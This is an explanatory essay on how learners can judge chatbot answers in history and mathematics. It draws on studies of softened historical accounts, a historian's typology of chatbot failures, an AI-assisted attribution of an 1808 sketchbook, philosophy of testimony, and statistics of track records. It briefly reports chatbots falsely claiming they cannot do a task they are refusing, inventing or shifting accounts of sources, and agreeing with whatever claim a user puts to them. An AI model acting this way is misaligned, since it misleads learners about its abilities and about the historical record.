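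We learn little from either test about the most disputed questions. Gao and colleagues dropped questions so contested that historians could not agree on stable criteria for marking them. The Polish exam kept questions of interpretation but barely penalised essays for arguing the wrong side.

### Softened and falsely balanced accounts

An account can also mislead by making an event sound milder than it was. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested for this with 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. In 1957, for example, a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated nearby villages, but Soviet officials kept silent or called it a small industrial accident.

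The researchers then asked five mid-sized models about each event in eleven formats, including a plain question, a textbook passage and a museum label. Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account. When requests were neutral, the share of responses not judged closer to it ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

Very few of these responses presented the distortion as true. GPT-4.1-mini gave roughly 115 problem responses in every 1,000. About 63 of these left out or softened the worst facts, 33 treated the two accounts as equally valid, and one fully endorsed the distortion. The rest were mostly right. A softened response might describe a genocide as "population displacement during conflict", which a learner is less likely to question than an outright denial.

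The format made a large difference. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most problems, while fact checks and textbook passages were among the formats with the fewest. A learner who wants to know what happened should therefore ask for a textbook-style account with sources, even if the assignment is a speech.

When the researchers asked for the distorted version, between 80.7% and 96.9% of responses were no longer closer to the facts than to the distortion. This is a concern for propaganda, but someone who requests a one-sided text knows what they asked for. The danger for a learner is asking a slanted question without noticing the slant, such as why a country was falsely accused of a massacre. The experiment did not test how models respond to milder slants.

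These results are a rough guide. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, the models were not the leading ones, and the judges often disagreed about how serious a problem was. However, on a sample of 30 responses, the judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time.

### Waddington's four kinds of failure

The historian Lorna Waddington (2026), who teaches at the University of Leeds, gives a more detailed account of such failures in *The Presence of Absence*. She begins by asking ChatGPT when in 1938 *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book, came out. ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After Waddington corrected it, ChatGPT pointed to a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Waddington looked up the mention and found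 that it was real.

In a later session, ChatGPT denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned the book. In a third session, it recommended a "scholarly resource" that was a neo-Nazi edition containing a tribute to Streicher as a martyr.

From sessions with seven chatbots, Waddington sorts such failures into four kinds:

| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural absence | The answer leaves out a whole body of knowledge | Four models explained forest management without mentioning Indigenous practices |
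| Governed suppression | The chatbot won't help, but claims that it can't | One claimed to lack the capacity to analyse a well-known record of a 1937 meeting with Hitler |
| Representational distortion | The answer covers the right material but gets its meaning wrong | One described caricatures of Jewish politicians on a German election poster as idealised "Aryans" |
| Epistemic instability | The chatbot invents or changes its account of a source, or of itself | Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart |

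Waddington argues that only people who already know the material can see these failures, and they are the people who least need the tool. This seems right about omissions. The forestry answers were detailed and well organised, and nothing in them would have led a beginner to think of Indigenous practices. When Waddington asked why the answers left these practices out, the models apologised and added them but didn't explain the omission. One model attributed it to a "conventional Western forestry framework" only after a second challenge. That explanation may not be reliable, since Waddington also describes ChatGPT giving a nonsensical reason for one of its refusals.

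The argument is less convincing for some of the other errors, because beginners could have caught them with ordinary checks, though they would first have needed a reason to check. A library catalogue lists Hiemer as the author of *Der Giftpilz*. A student who asked about Goebbels twice could have received contradictory answers. The preface of the neo-Nazi edition would have alarmed most students who opened it.

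Deciding what counts as an omission also takes judgement, because any short answer about forests leaves out most of what people know about them. Waddington has good reason to think that such an answer should include Indigenous practices, since mainstream environmental research covers them extensively. But a learner can't apply that standard without knowing the research.

Waddington's account rests on documented sessions, not a controlled sample. It shows that these failures happen and that chatbots from different companies fail in similar ways, but it can't show how often because it doesn't count the sessions that went well. Waddington mostly studies Nazi Germany and political violence, where chatbots are probably more likely to refuse than on most historical topics. Waddington also concludes that the failures are not bugs to be fixed. The evidence for this is thinner, although one newer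 model left out Indigenous forestry again in March 2026.

Waddington is not hostile to the technology. Besides the Goebbels entry, it led to Japanese foreign ministry records that Waddington had not known about.

### The anonymous sketchbook of 1808

The best evidence that a model can do more than write fluently about history comes from Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University. Yale University owns an anonymous sketchbook of a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. It has drawings on 34 of its 84 pages, and only three of the drawings are dated. Humphries had been trying to identify the artist since 2022. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes giving the problem to a new OpenAI model, which produced a name in 22 minutes.

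Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind the identification. The model found an entry for 6 June 1808 in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. The entry recorded that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, was leaving for the interior. This fitted a drawing in the sketchbook, dated 8 June, of Chaudière Falls at modern Ottawa.

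So far, this was only a plausible guess, since thousands of people travelled that route. But the model also found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned a diary Chabot had kept on the journey, and it predicted that the diary would confirm the attribution. Humphries ordered a copy from the archives and compared it with the sketchbook. Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026) notes that the dates and places matched and the handwriting looked the same, though Humphries is not a handwriting expert. On 18 June Chabot arrived at Fort St Joseph and wrote "I made a sketch", then described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

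The attribution was testable because the question had one right answer and naming Chabot implied specific things about a document Humphries hadn't yet seen. If the diary had placed Chabot somewhere else on 18 June, that would have been strong evidence against the attribution. The diary had also survived, and an archive could copy it. By contrast, a claim about how far fear of Russia influenced German leaders doesn't predict exactly what any one document will contain.

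Humphries also gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.2, which named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Its agreement adds a little support, but much less than the diary does, because both models could have relied on the same entry by Frobisher.

According to *The Implications of Fast History* (Humphries, 2026), Abe Zettek, a curator at Fort William Historical Park, and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had already identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing an exhibition. Zettek later found the diary too. They had not published their findings or put them online, so the model almost certainly didn't copy them.

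Some readers of the first post objected that the sketchbook was not typical of historians' work. Humphries replies that two professionals had worked on the same problem and followed a remarkably similar path. This is a good answer to the charge that the task was artificial, but identifying an artist is a different kind of problem from explaining a war. Humphries also accepts that progress in mathematics and programming may not carry over to the humanities.

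The sketchbook is also a single success, so we can't estimate a success rate from it, or a failure rate from Waddington's sessions. 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with Humphries, adds that Yale had not yet acted on the attribution. Humphries said that people could have done the same work, but that checking hundreds of names would have taken them far longer.

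An expert did the final checking here, as in Waddington's cases, but a beginner could have done part of it. Once someone has pointed out which diary to read, it takes no training to see that the diary and a sketchbook record the same traveller at the same fort.

Some historical sources can be partly checked the way mathematics can. Humphries had the same model correct an 8,002-row transcription of an old account book by testing the sums. If the page lists 3 yards of cloth at 4 shillings a yard for 12 shillings, and the transcription gives the total as 17, the arithmetic exposes the error. But it can't reveal whether the model has misread a customer's name.

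### Checking an account for omissions and one-sidedness

Most accounts of causes and motives contain no calculations to check and make no predictions that could be tested against an unread diary. A learner can still find out a good deal about how one-sided they are.

The first step is to ask for rival accounts and the evidence against each. For July 1914, a student could ask for the main explanations of Germany's decisions and, for each, the strongest evidence against it, a historian who defends it, and the title of that historian's work. The names matter because a model can write a rival account of almost anything, including one that no serious historian holds. The student then needs to confirm that the works exist and that they defend those explanations.

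Models tend to agree with a claim, so it also helps to try competing claims in separate conversations. A student could ask in one whether fear of Russia was Germany's main motive, and in another whether ambition was. If the model agrees both times, the student can't use its agreement to judge which motive was more important.

Omissions are harder to find, but a learner can compare the generated account with the headings of an encyclopedia article or the contents page of a textbook. If an article on the July crisis has sections on Serbia, Russia, France and Britain, and the generated account covers only Germany and Austria-Hungary, the learner can ask about the other four countries. *The leading AI models are now good historians* describes models as very good at finding the median viewpoint on an issue, so minority views and recent challenges may be the most likely omissions.

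A few other questions help even without such a list:

- When does the account begin, and would an earlier or later start change who seems responsible?
- Whose point of view is missing? The student can ask what a Serbian or Russian historian would add.
- Does the wording hide who did what? "Villages were affected" and "population displacement" both leave out the people responsible.

The answers still come from the model, and Waddington had to challenge one twice, so a learner should also compare the account with named scholarship. Reviews in history journals are a good place to start because they are short and the reviewer usually explains what a book argues and where other historians disagree. The introduction to a recent academic book often summarises the whole debate. Waddington's students spend nine weeks comparing generated answers with scholarship, and learn that they can't use a machine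 to review a book they haven't read.

A learner should hold the conclusion less firmly than the facts. Hitchcock (2026) argues in *History is a human craft* that no historical interpretation, however durable, should be immune to change. A student could write: "Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary on 6 July 1914. Many historians think that fear of Russia influenced the decision, but they disagree about how much." The chancellor's telegram supports the first sentence, but the second might need rewriting if someone found the notes Riezler made that July.

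## Relying on answers that nobody has checked

People learn most of what they know by being told it. Nobody remembers being born, for example, so everyone takes their own date of birth on trust. A learner who cannot check a generated answer is in a similar position, but the usual reasons for trusting people may not apply to a language model.

### When deferring is more rational than thinking for oneself

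*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needed its carburettor rebuilt. Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

Hardwig argues that beliefs can be rational even when the people who hold them can't check the evidence. If a cancer researcher has good evidence that a drug doesn't work, and a patient has good reason to think the researcher has that evidence, then the patient has good reason to believe the drug doesn't work, even if the patient could never understand the research. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

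Thinking for oneself can be less rational than relying on an expert. A patient who reads about heart disease for a weekend and then overrules a cardiologist has replaced a tested opinion with a crude one. Asking other doctors about the cardiologist is sensible, but the patient then relies on their judgment too. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom didn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

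Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who seems to be biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend judgement if possible.

Hardwig's argument works only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence. A student may believe a teacher who believes a textbook, but the textbook must ultimately rely on a historian who read the telegram. When a model answers from memory, the chain may lead back through its training text to that historian, or the answer may have no evidence behind it, as when two chatbots invented wartime diaries for Setsuko S. The learner sees the same kind of text in both cases, so the argument supports relying on a model only if the learner has some reason to think the evidence exists.

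### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without becoming an expert, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, suggest starting from the same list when judging a chatbot. They wrote about the chatbots of 2023, but most of the difficulties they describe remain.

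**Arguments.** A novice usually can't follow experts' arguments well enough to judge them. But if one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on speed and smoothness, because a trained debater has both. Models also have both and can generate a reply to almost any objection, so arguing well is weak evidence that a model is right. Confirming each step of the argument would give the learner much better evidence, but a learner who does that has checked the answer.

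Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking them. In general, a second opinion adds support only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

The same applies to asking a second model. Suppose that one model is right 90% of the time and that, when it is right, a second model gives the same answer 90% of the time. The value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistake:

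| How often the second model repeats the first one's wrong answer | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 93.1% |
| 5% | 99.4% |

In the top row, asking the second model was a waste of time. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that AI systems trained on overlapping data for similar goals may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways. Goldman also points out that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who copy one another. By the same reasoning, the judgment of one historian who has read the documents may be stronger evidence than the agreement of five chatbots.

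A person's degree shows that established experts were satisfied with what that person knew. Models have exam results instead, which are weaker evidence of how they will do on other questions. Heersmink and colleagues raise a further problem, which they call an "epistemic responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Grindrod. An expert can usually vouch that a thermometer or a scanner is working properly, but nobody can vouch for everything a chatbot outputs, because even experts often can't explain why a prompt produced a particular answer. Experts can still judge single answers and warn people where errors are likely.

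**Bias.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model has no financial interests of its own, but its developer does, and the model may have picked up biases from its training text. Learners can't inspect that text for most models, but they can be more careful with questions in which the developer has a stake, such as how governments should regulate AI. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, because the experts all agree. The same is true of a bias in most of the books on a subject, and therefore in every model trained on them.

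Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers because those answers become easy to check later. In 2000, it took an astronomer to say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to tell. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, luck is a poor explanation, and the novice can conclude that the astronomer knows something about the subject.

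A learner can check many of a model's mathematical answers within minutes. Such checks are possible in history, but rarer. The diary confirmed who drew the 1808 sketchbook, for example, but no document is likely to settle how much German leaders feared Russia. The best kind of evidence on Goldman's list is therefore easy to collect in mathematics but often missing in history, where the learner may need it more.

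Goldman also allows trust in proven experts to extend to the people they train. This reasoning works less well for extending trust in a model to its new versions. Magnus points out that developers may change a chatbot even between major updates. If it stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the developer may have fixed only that answer.

### Four views of generated answers

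Philosophers disagree about what kind of source a chatbot is, and so about whether a learner should trust it at all.

#### The usual ways of judging a source fail

Magnus considers five methods that overlap with Goldman's and finds that chatbots undermine all of them. Judging whether an answer is plausible, for example, can only rule answers out. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", an obscure label from the philosophy of science, one answer was that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The label itself shows that this is wrong, but an answer that named some Rudner and some Douglas would have looked fine and could still have been false. Magnus thinks the underlying problem is that a chatbot models how people talk but has no separate model of the world they are talking about.

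Magnus discusses an objection based on the board game Othello. Researchers trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found good evidence that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Predicting text can therefore produce a model of what the text is about. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also been trained on discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello* and much else, any of which could cause it to make mistakes in a game.

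That reply is less convincing in late 2026, now that general-purpose models can write long proofs that Lean accepts. But Magnus's practical advice, that people shouldn't trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, is still sound. A low error rate on the relevant kind of question could be such a reason, though Magnus doubts that any single rate means much, because errors depend on the topic, the wording and the chatbot's version.

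#### A distinct kind of testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people believe because someone said or wrote it. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that most theories of testimony assume a human speaker, and proposes a separate category called "AI-testimony". To count as AI-testimony, an output must state or imply a claim, an AI must generate it with no human directly involved in producing or delivering it, and receiving it must feel similar to being told something by a person. A phone that reads out a message from your brother doesn't qualify, because the testimony is your brother's, and a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction doesn't qualify either.

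One objection is that a new category doesn't help a learner decide what to believe, since an invented date can feel as much like human testimony as a correct one. Freiman would presumably answer that the category is meant to let philosophers study what people learn from machines without treating the machines as people. It may also help learners a little, by reminding them that habits formed with human speakers may not suit a chatbot. Heersmink and colleagues think one reason people trust chatbots too readily is that the answers look like testimony.

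#### An instrument with a track record

On one view, an AI model is an instrument like a thermometer. It doesn't need to understand its subject, and all that matters is how often it is right. Marchal and colleagues partly agree. They write that an AI system can give justified answers without understanding the truth if it reliably tracks it, but they also want systems to show their reasoning and be honest about their limits.

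Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, objects that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. A model can reliably pass on information that people have already established, but it doesn't grasp why the information is true. Hila argues that people who settle for this will gradually stop trying to understand things themselves. Defenders of the instrument view can reply, with Hardwig, that nobody understands the evidence for most of what they believe. Hila also allows people to fall back on judging the reliability of their sources when they can't judge a claim itself. The objection is strongest for learners, who often ask because they want to understand.

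A more practical objection is that a model's reliability varies much more than a thermometer's. In March 2023, ChatGPT's answer to one of the Heersmink team dated Leonardo da Vinci's *Mona Lisa* to 1815, nearly 300 years after he died. Most of its answers at the time were correct, and by July it dated the painting to 1502. The instrument view can accommodate this only if learners judge the model by a separate track record for each kind of question.

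#### Trust needs someone who can be held responsible

Freiman describes a rival tradition in which a speaker must be answerable for what they say. If a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the user. The philosopher Annette Baier holds that someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. On this view, learners can rely on a chatbot but can't trust it.

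The best objection to the responsibility view comes from within the same tradition. Elizabeth Fricker calls a recorded station announcement "fake testimony", but accepts that a traveller who finds out it is automated can still reasonably believe it. So people can learn from a source that can't be held responsible. A defender of the view can reply that responsibility still matters when a source makes an error. The editors of an encyclopedia, for example, can publish a correction and have reputations to protect. Freiman notes that responsibility for a chatbot's output is spread over many people, and leaves open how to divide it. If a student puts a generated claim in an essay, the teacher will probably hold the student responsible for it.

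The most useful question a learner can ask about an unchecked answer is how often the model is right on similar questions, which is the question the instrument view suggests. The responsibility view adds the question of who would notice and correct a mistake.

### Proofs that the believer has not followed

Most people who believe that there is no formula for solving every quintic equation have never read a proof. They take the theorem on trust, as they might a historical date, even though mathematicians are supposed to have proofs.

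According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge*, Burge was among the first to argue that people have a basic warrant for relying on others' words. He held that people may accept a claim that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. They don't first need evidence that the speaker is reliable.

Burge later extended this work to computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The computer checked far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that the theorem rested partly on experience, because believing it meant trusting a physical machine. Burge argued that someone who accepts a computer's result can still have the kind of warrant traditionally associated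 with mathematics, which doesn't get its force from observation.

Burge's principle gives a learner only a default warrant for believing a chatbot's answer. Heersmink and colleagues point out that a chatbot's inventions are as easy to understand as its correct answers, so the principle would seem to give a learner some warrant for believing both, which looks too generous. But a learner who knows that chatbots sometimes make things up has a reason to doubt an unchecked answer. That reason is much weaker for a proof that several independent programs have checked.

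Kenny Easwaran asks why mathematicians refuse to count some very reliable methods as proofs. One such method tests whether a large number is prime by picking smaller numbers at random and doing a calculation with each. If the large number isn't prime, each calculation has at least a 75% chance of revealing that, so a non-prime has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing twenty of them. Relying on this test is probably safer than relying on a long published proof, which could easily contain a mistake.

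According to Easwaran, ordinary proofs are transferable, so an expert doesn't have to trust the author. A list of twenty numbers isn't transferable, because the reader can't tell whether the author picked them at random or searched for ones that give the desired result. Similarly, if someone posts twenty impressive answers from a chatbot, readers can't tell how many bad ones that person left out.

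A reader with a computer could repeat the prime test with new random numbers. This would give them good reason to believe the result, but they would be relying on the new test rather than on what the author wrote. Similarly, anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, but no expert has been convinced by reading them. A learner can reasonably believe such a theorem without being able to explain why it is true.

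### From checked questions to unchecked ones

Suppose a student checks thirty of a model's answers, and all are right. Can the student now trust answers from it that are impossible to check?

Thirty correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, even about the same kind of question. A model with an error rate of 9.5% has a 90.5% chance of getting each question right, and 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. Such a model would therefore get thirty in a row right about one time in twenty. Statisticians would say that the student can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 9.5%. The table shows the limit for other numbers of questions:

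| Correct answers in a row | Error rate that 95% confidence still allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of questions approximates the limit. One mistake among the thirty would raise it to about 15%.

These limits assume that the checked questions are a random sample of the questions the student cares about, but checkable questions usually aren't. Developers can train models most easily on questions that a program can mark, so models may well be better at the questions a learner can check than at the rest. OpenAI's o3, for example, was much better at giving final answers than at writing proofs.

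The problem can be worse in history. Suppose a learner tests a model on thirty Irish households whose 1841 census returns survived the fire in Dublin, and it gets every name right. People could transcribe those returns and put them online, so the model may have seen them in training or found them by searching. It can't have seen a return that burned before anyone copied it, so its thirty correct answers give the learner almost no reason to trust its answer about a household whose return was lost that way.

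Magnus points out that if a colleague is right about everything you already know on a topic, you can usually trust them a little further, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. With a chatbot, it may not be much of a coincidence, because learners mostly know what is in textbooks and popular books, which is also what models have seen most often in training. ChatGPT 3.5 gave Magnus a good answer about a much-discussed topic, then terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. Current models should do better, but obscure questions are still harder for them.

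Even on questions of the same kind, one correct answer doesn't show that a model will be right next time. GPT-5.1, for example, answered some mechanics questions correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. A learner who asks each test question only once won't notice this, so it helps to ask a few of them again in different words.

A track record is still worth having, and a learner can make it much more relevant by sampling. Suppose a model has generated 200 claims about a town's history. Checking all of them would take weeks, but the learner could pick 20 at random and check them at the local archive. If all 20 are right, the learner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the 200 are wrong. Random choice matters because choosing the claims that look easiest to check brings back the original problem. If some of the 20 can't be checked, the learner can't draw any conclusion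 about claims of that sort from the others.

### A rule for deciding whether to rely on an answer

How sure a learner needs to be depends on what the answer is for. Suppose relying on a right answer brings a benefit B, relying on a wrong one brings a loss L, and the chance that the answer is wrong is e. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if (1 − e)B is greater than eL, which means that

e < B / (B + L).

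If the loss equals the benefit, an answer is worth using when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the chance of error has to be below 10%, and thirty correct answers in a row on the same kind of question would be just enough. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the chance of error has to be below 1%, and the learner would need about 300 correct answers in a row.

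Few learners can put numbers on these things, but they can usually answer three questions about the size of the loss:

- What would a mistake cost? A wrong date in a pub quiz costs a point, while a wrong drug dose could cost a life.
- Would someone correct it later? A student who revises from a wrong formula may find out in the next practice paper. If nobody is ever likely to notice the mistake, the student could go on believing it for years.
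- Will other beliefs depend on it? If ten later results use a wrong formula, all ten may be wrong.

A learner can use an unchecked answer if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct, and nothing else depends on the answer. If a mistake would do little harm at first, but nobody is likely to correct it or other work will depend on the answer, the learner should record the answer as unconfirmed and avoid building on it. If a mistake would do serious harm or could not be undone, the learner should have someone check the answer before acting on it, and do without it if nobody can.

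Higher stakes raise the amount of evidence a learner needs before acting on an answer, but they don't make the answer less likely to be true. A learner can therefore use an answer for a quiz and refuse to use the same answer in a dissertation without contradicting themselves.

#### A mathematical case: the shortest route

A student asks a model for the shortest round trip through 30 towns, and it gives a route of 1,240 kilometres. The student can use a map to check that the route visits every town and is 1,240 kilometres long. But there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes, so the student can't check by hand that none is shorter.

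The answer is good enough if the student is planning a delivery round. If a 1,200-kilometre route exists, the only consequence is that the van will travel an extra 40 kilometres each time until someone finds the shorter route.

The student might also want to use the answer in a dissertation about a quick method for planning routes. The quick method gives a route of 1,302 kilometres, and the student wants to write that this is within 5% of the shortest possible. That claim depends entirely on the part of the answer the student hasn't checked. If the shortest route is really 1,150 kilometres, the quick method's route is 13% longer. Examiners may not notice the error, and other students might rely on the figure.

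The student therefore needs a better reason than the model's answer to claim that the route is the shortest. Some programs can prove this, and 30 towns is a small problem for them, so the student could use one for a delegated check. Without that check, the student could write: "If 1,240 kilometres is the shortest possible, the quick method is within 5% of it." That sentence is true even if the model was wrong. The student could also write that the shortest route is *at most* 1,240 kilometres, which the student has already checked. In mathematics, a student can often make a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the model.

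#### A historical case: a household in 1841

A learner tracing ancestors in an Irish village asks a model who lived in the family's cottage in 1841. The model names Michael Byrne, aged 34, with a wife and four children. The learner cannot check this against the census return, which burned in 1922 and has no known copy.

The learner has no good estimate of how likely this answer is to be wrong. The model's marks on history exams don't help, and neither do its correct answers about households whose returns survived. It is reasonable to assume the name may be a guess unless the model can cite a source.

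The name is still useful as a search term, since a wasted search takes only an hour or so. The learner could look in Griffith's Valuation, a survey of Irish property from 1847 to 1864 that names the occupiers. If it lists a Michael Byrne at the cottage, the learner has good evidence that he lived there at the time of the survey. The listing supports the claim about 1841 less than it seems to, because the survey is online and the model may have taken the name from it.

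Adding Michael to the family tree is riskier, because the learner will then look for Michael's parents and grandparents. If each link in the tree has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that four links in a row are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If Michael himself is wrong, the learner may spend months researching another family's ancestors, and relatives who copy the tree will repeat the mistake. The learner should therefore keep Michael in a separate list of unconfirmed names.

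Carving the name on a family memorial would be worse still, because carving is expensive and nearly permanent. No number of correct answers about other families would justify it. A memorial to "the family who lived here" would be accurate even if the model had made Michael up.
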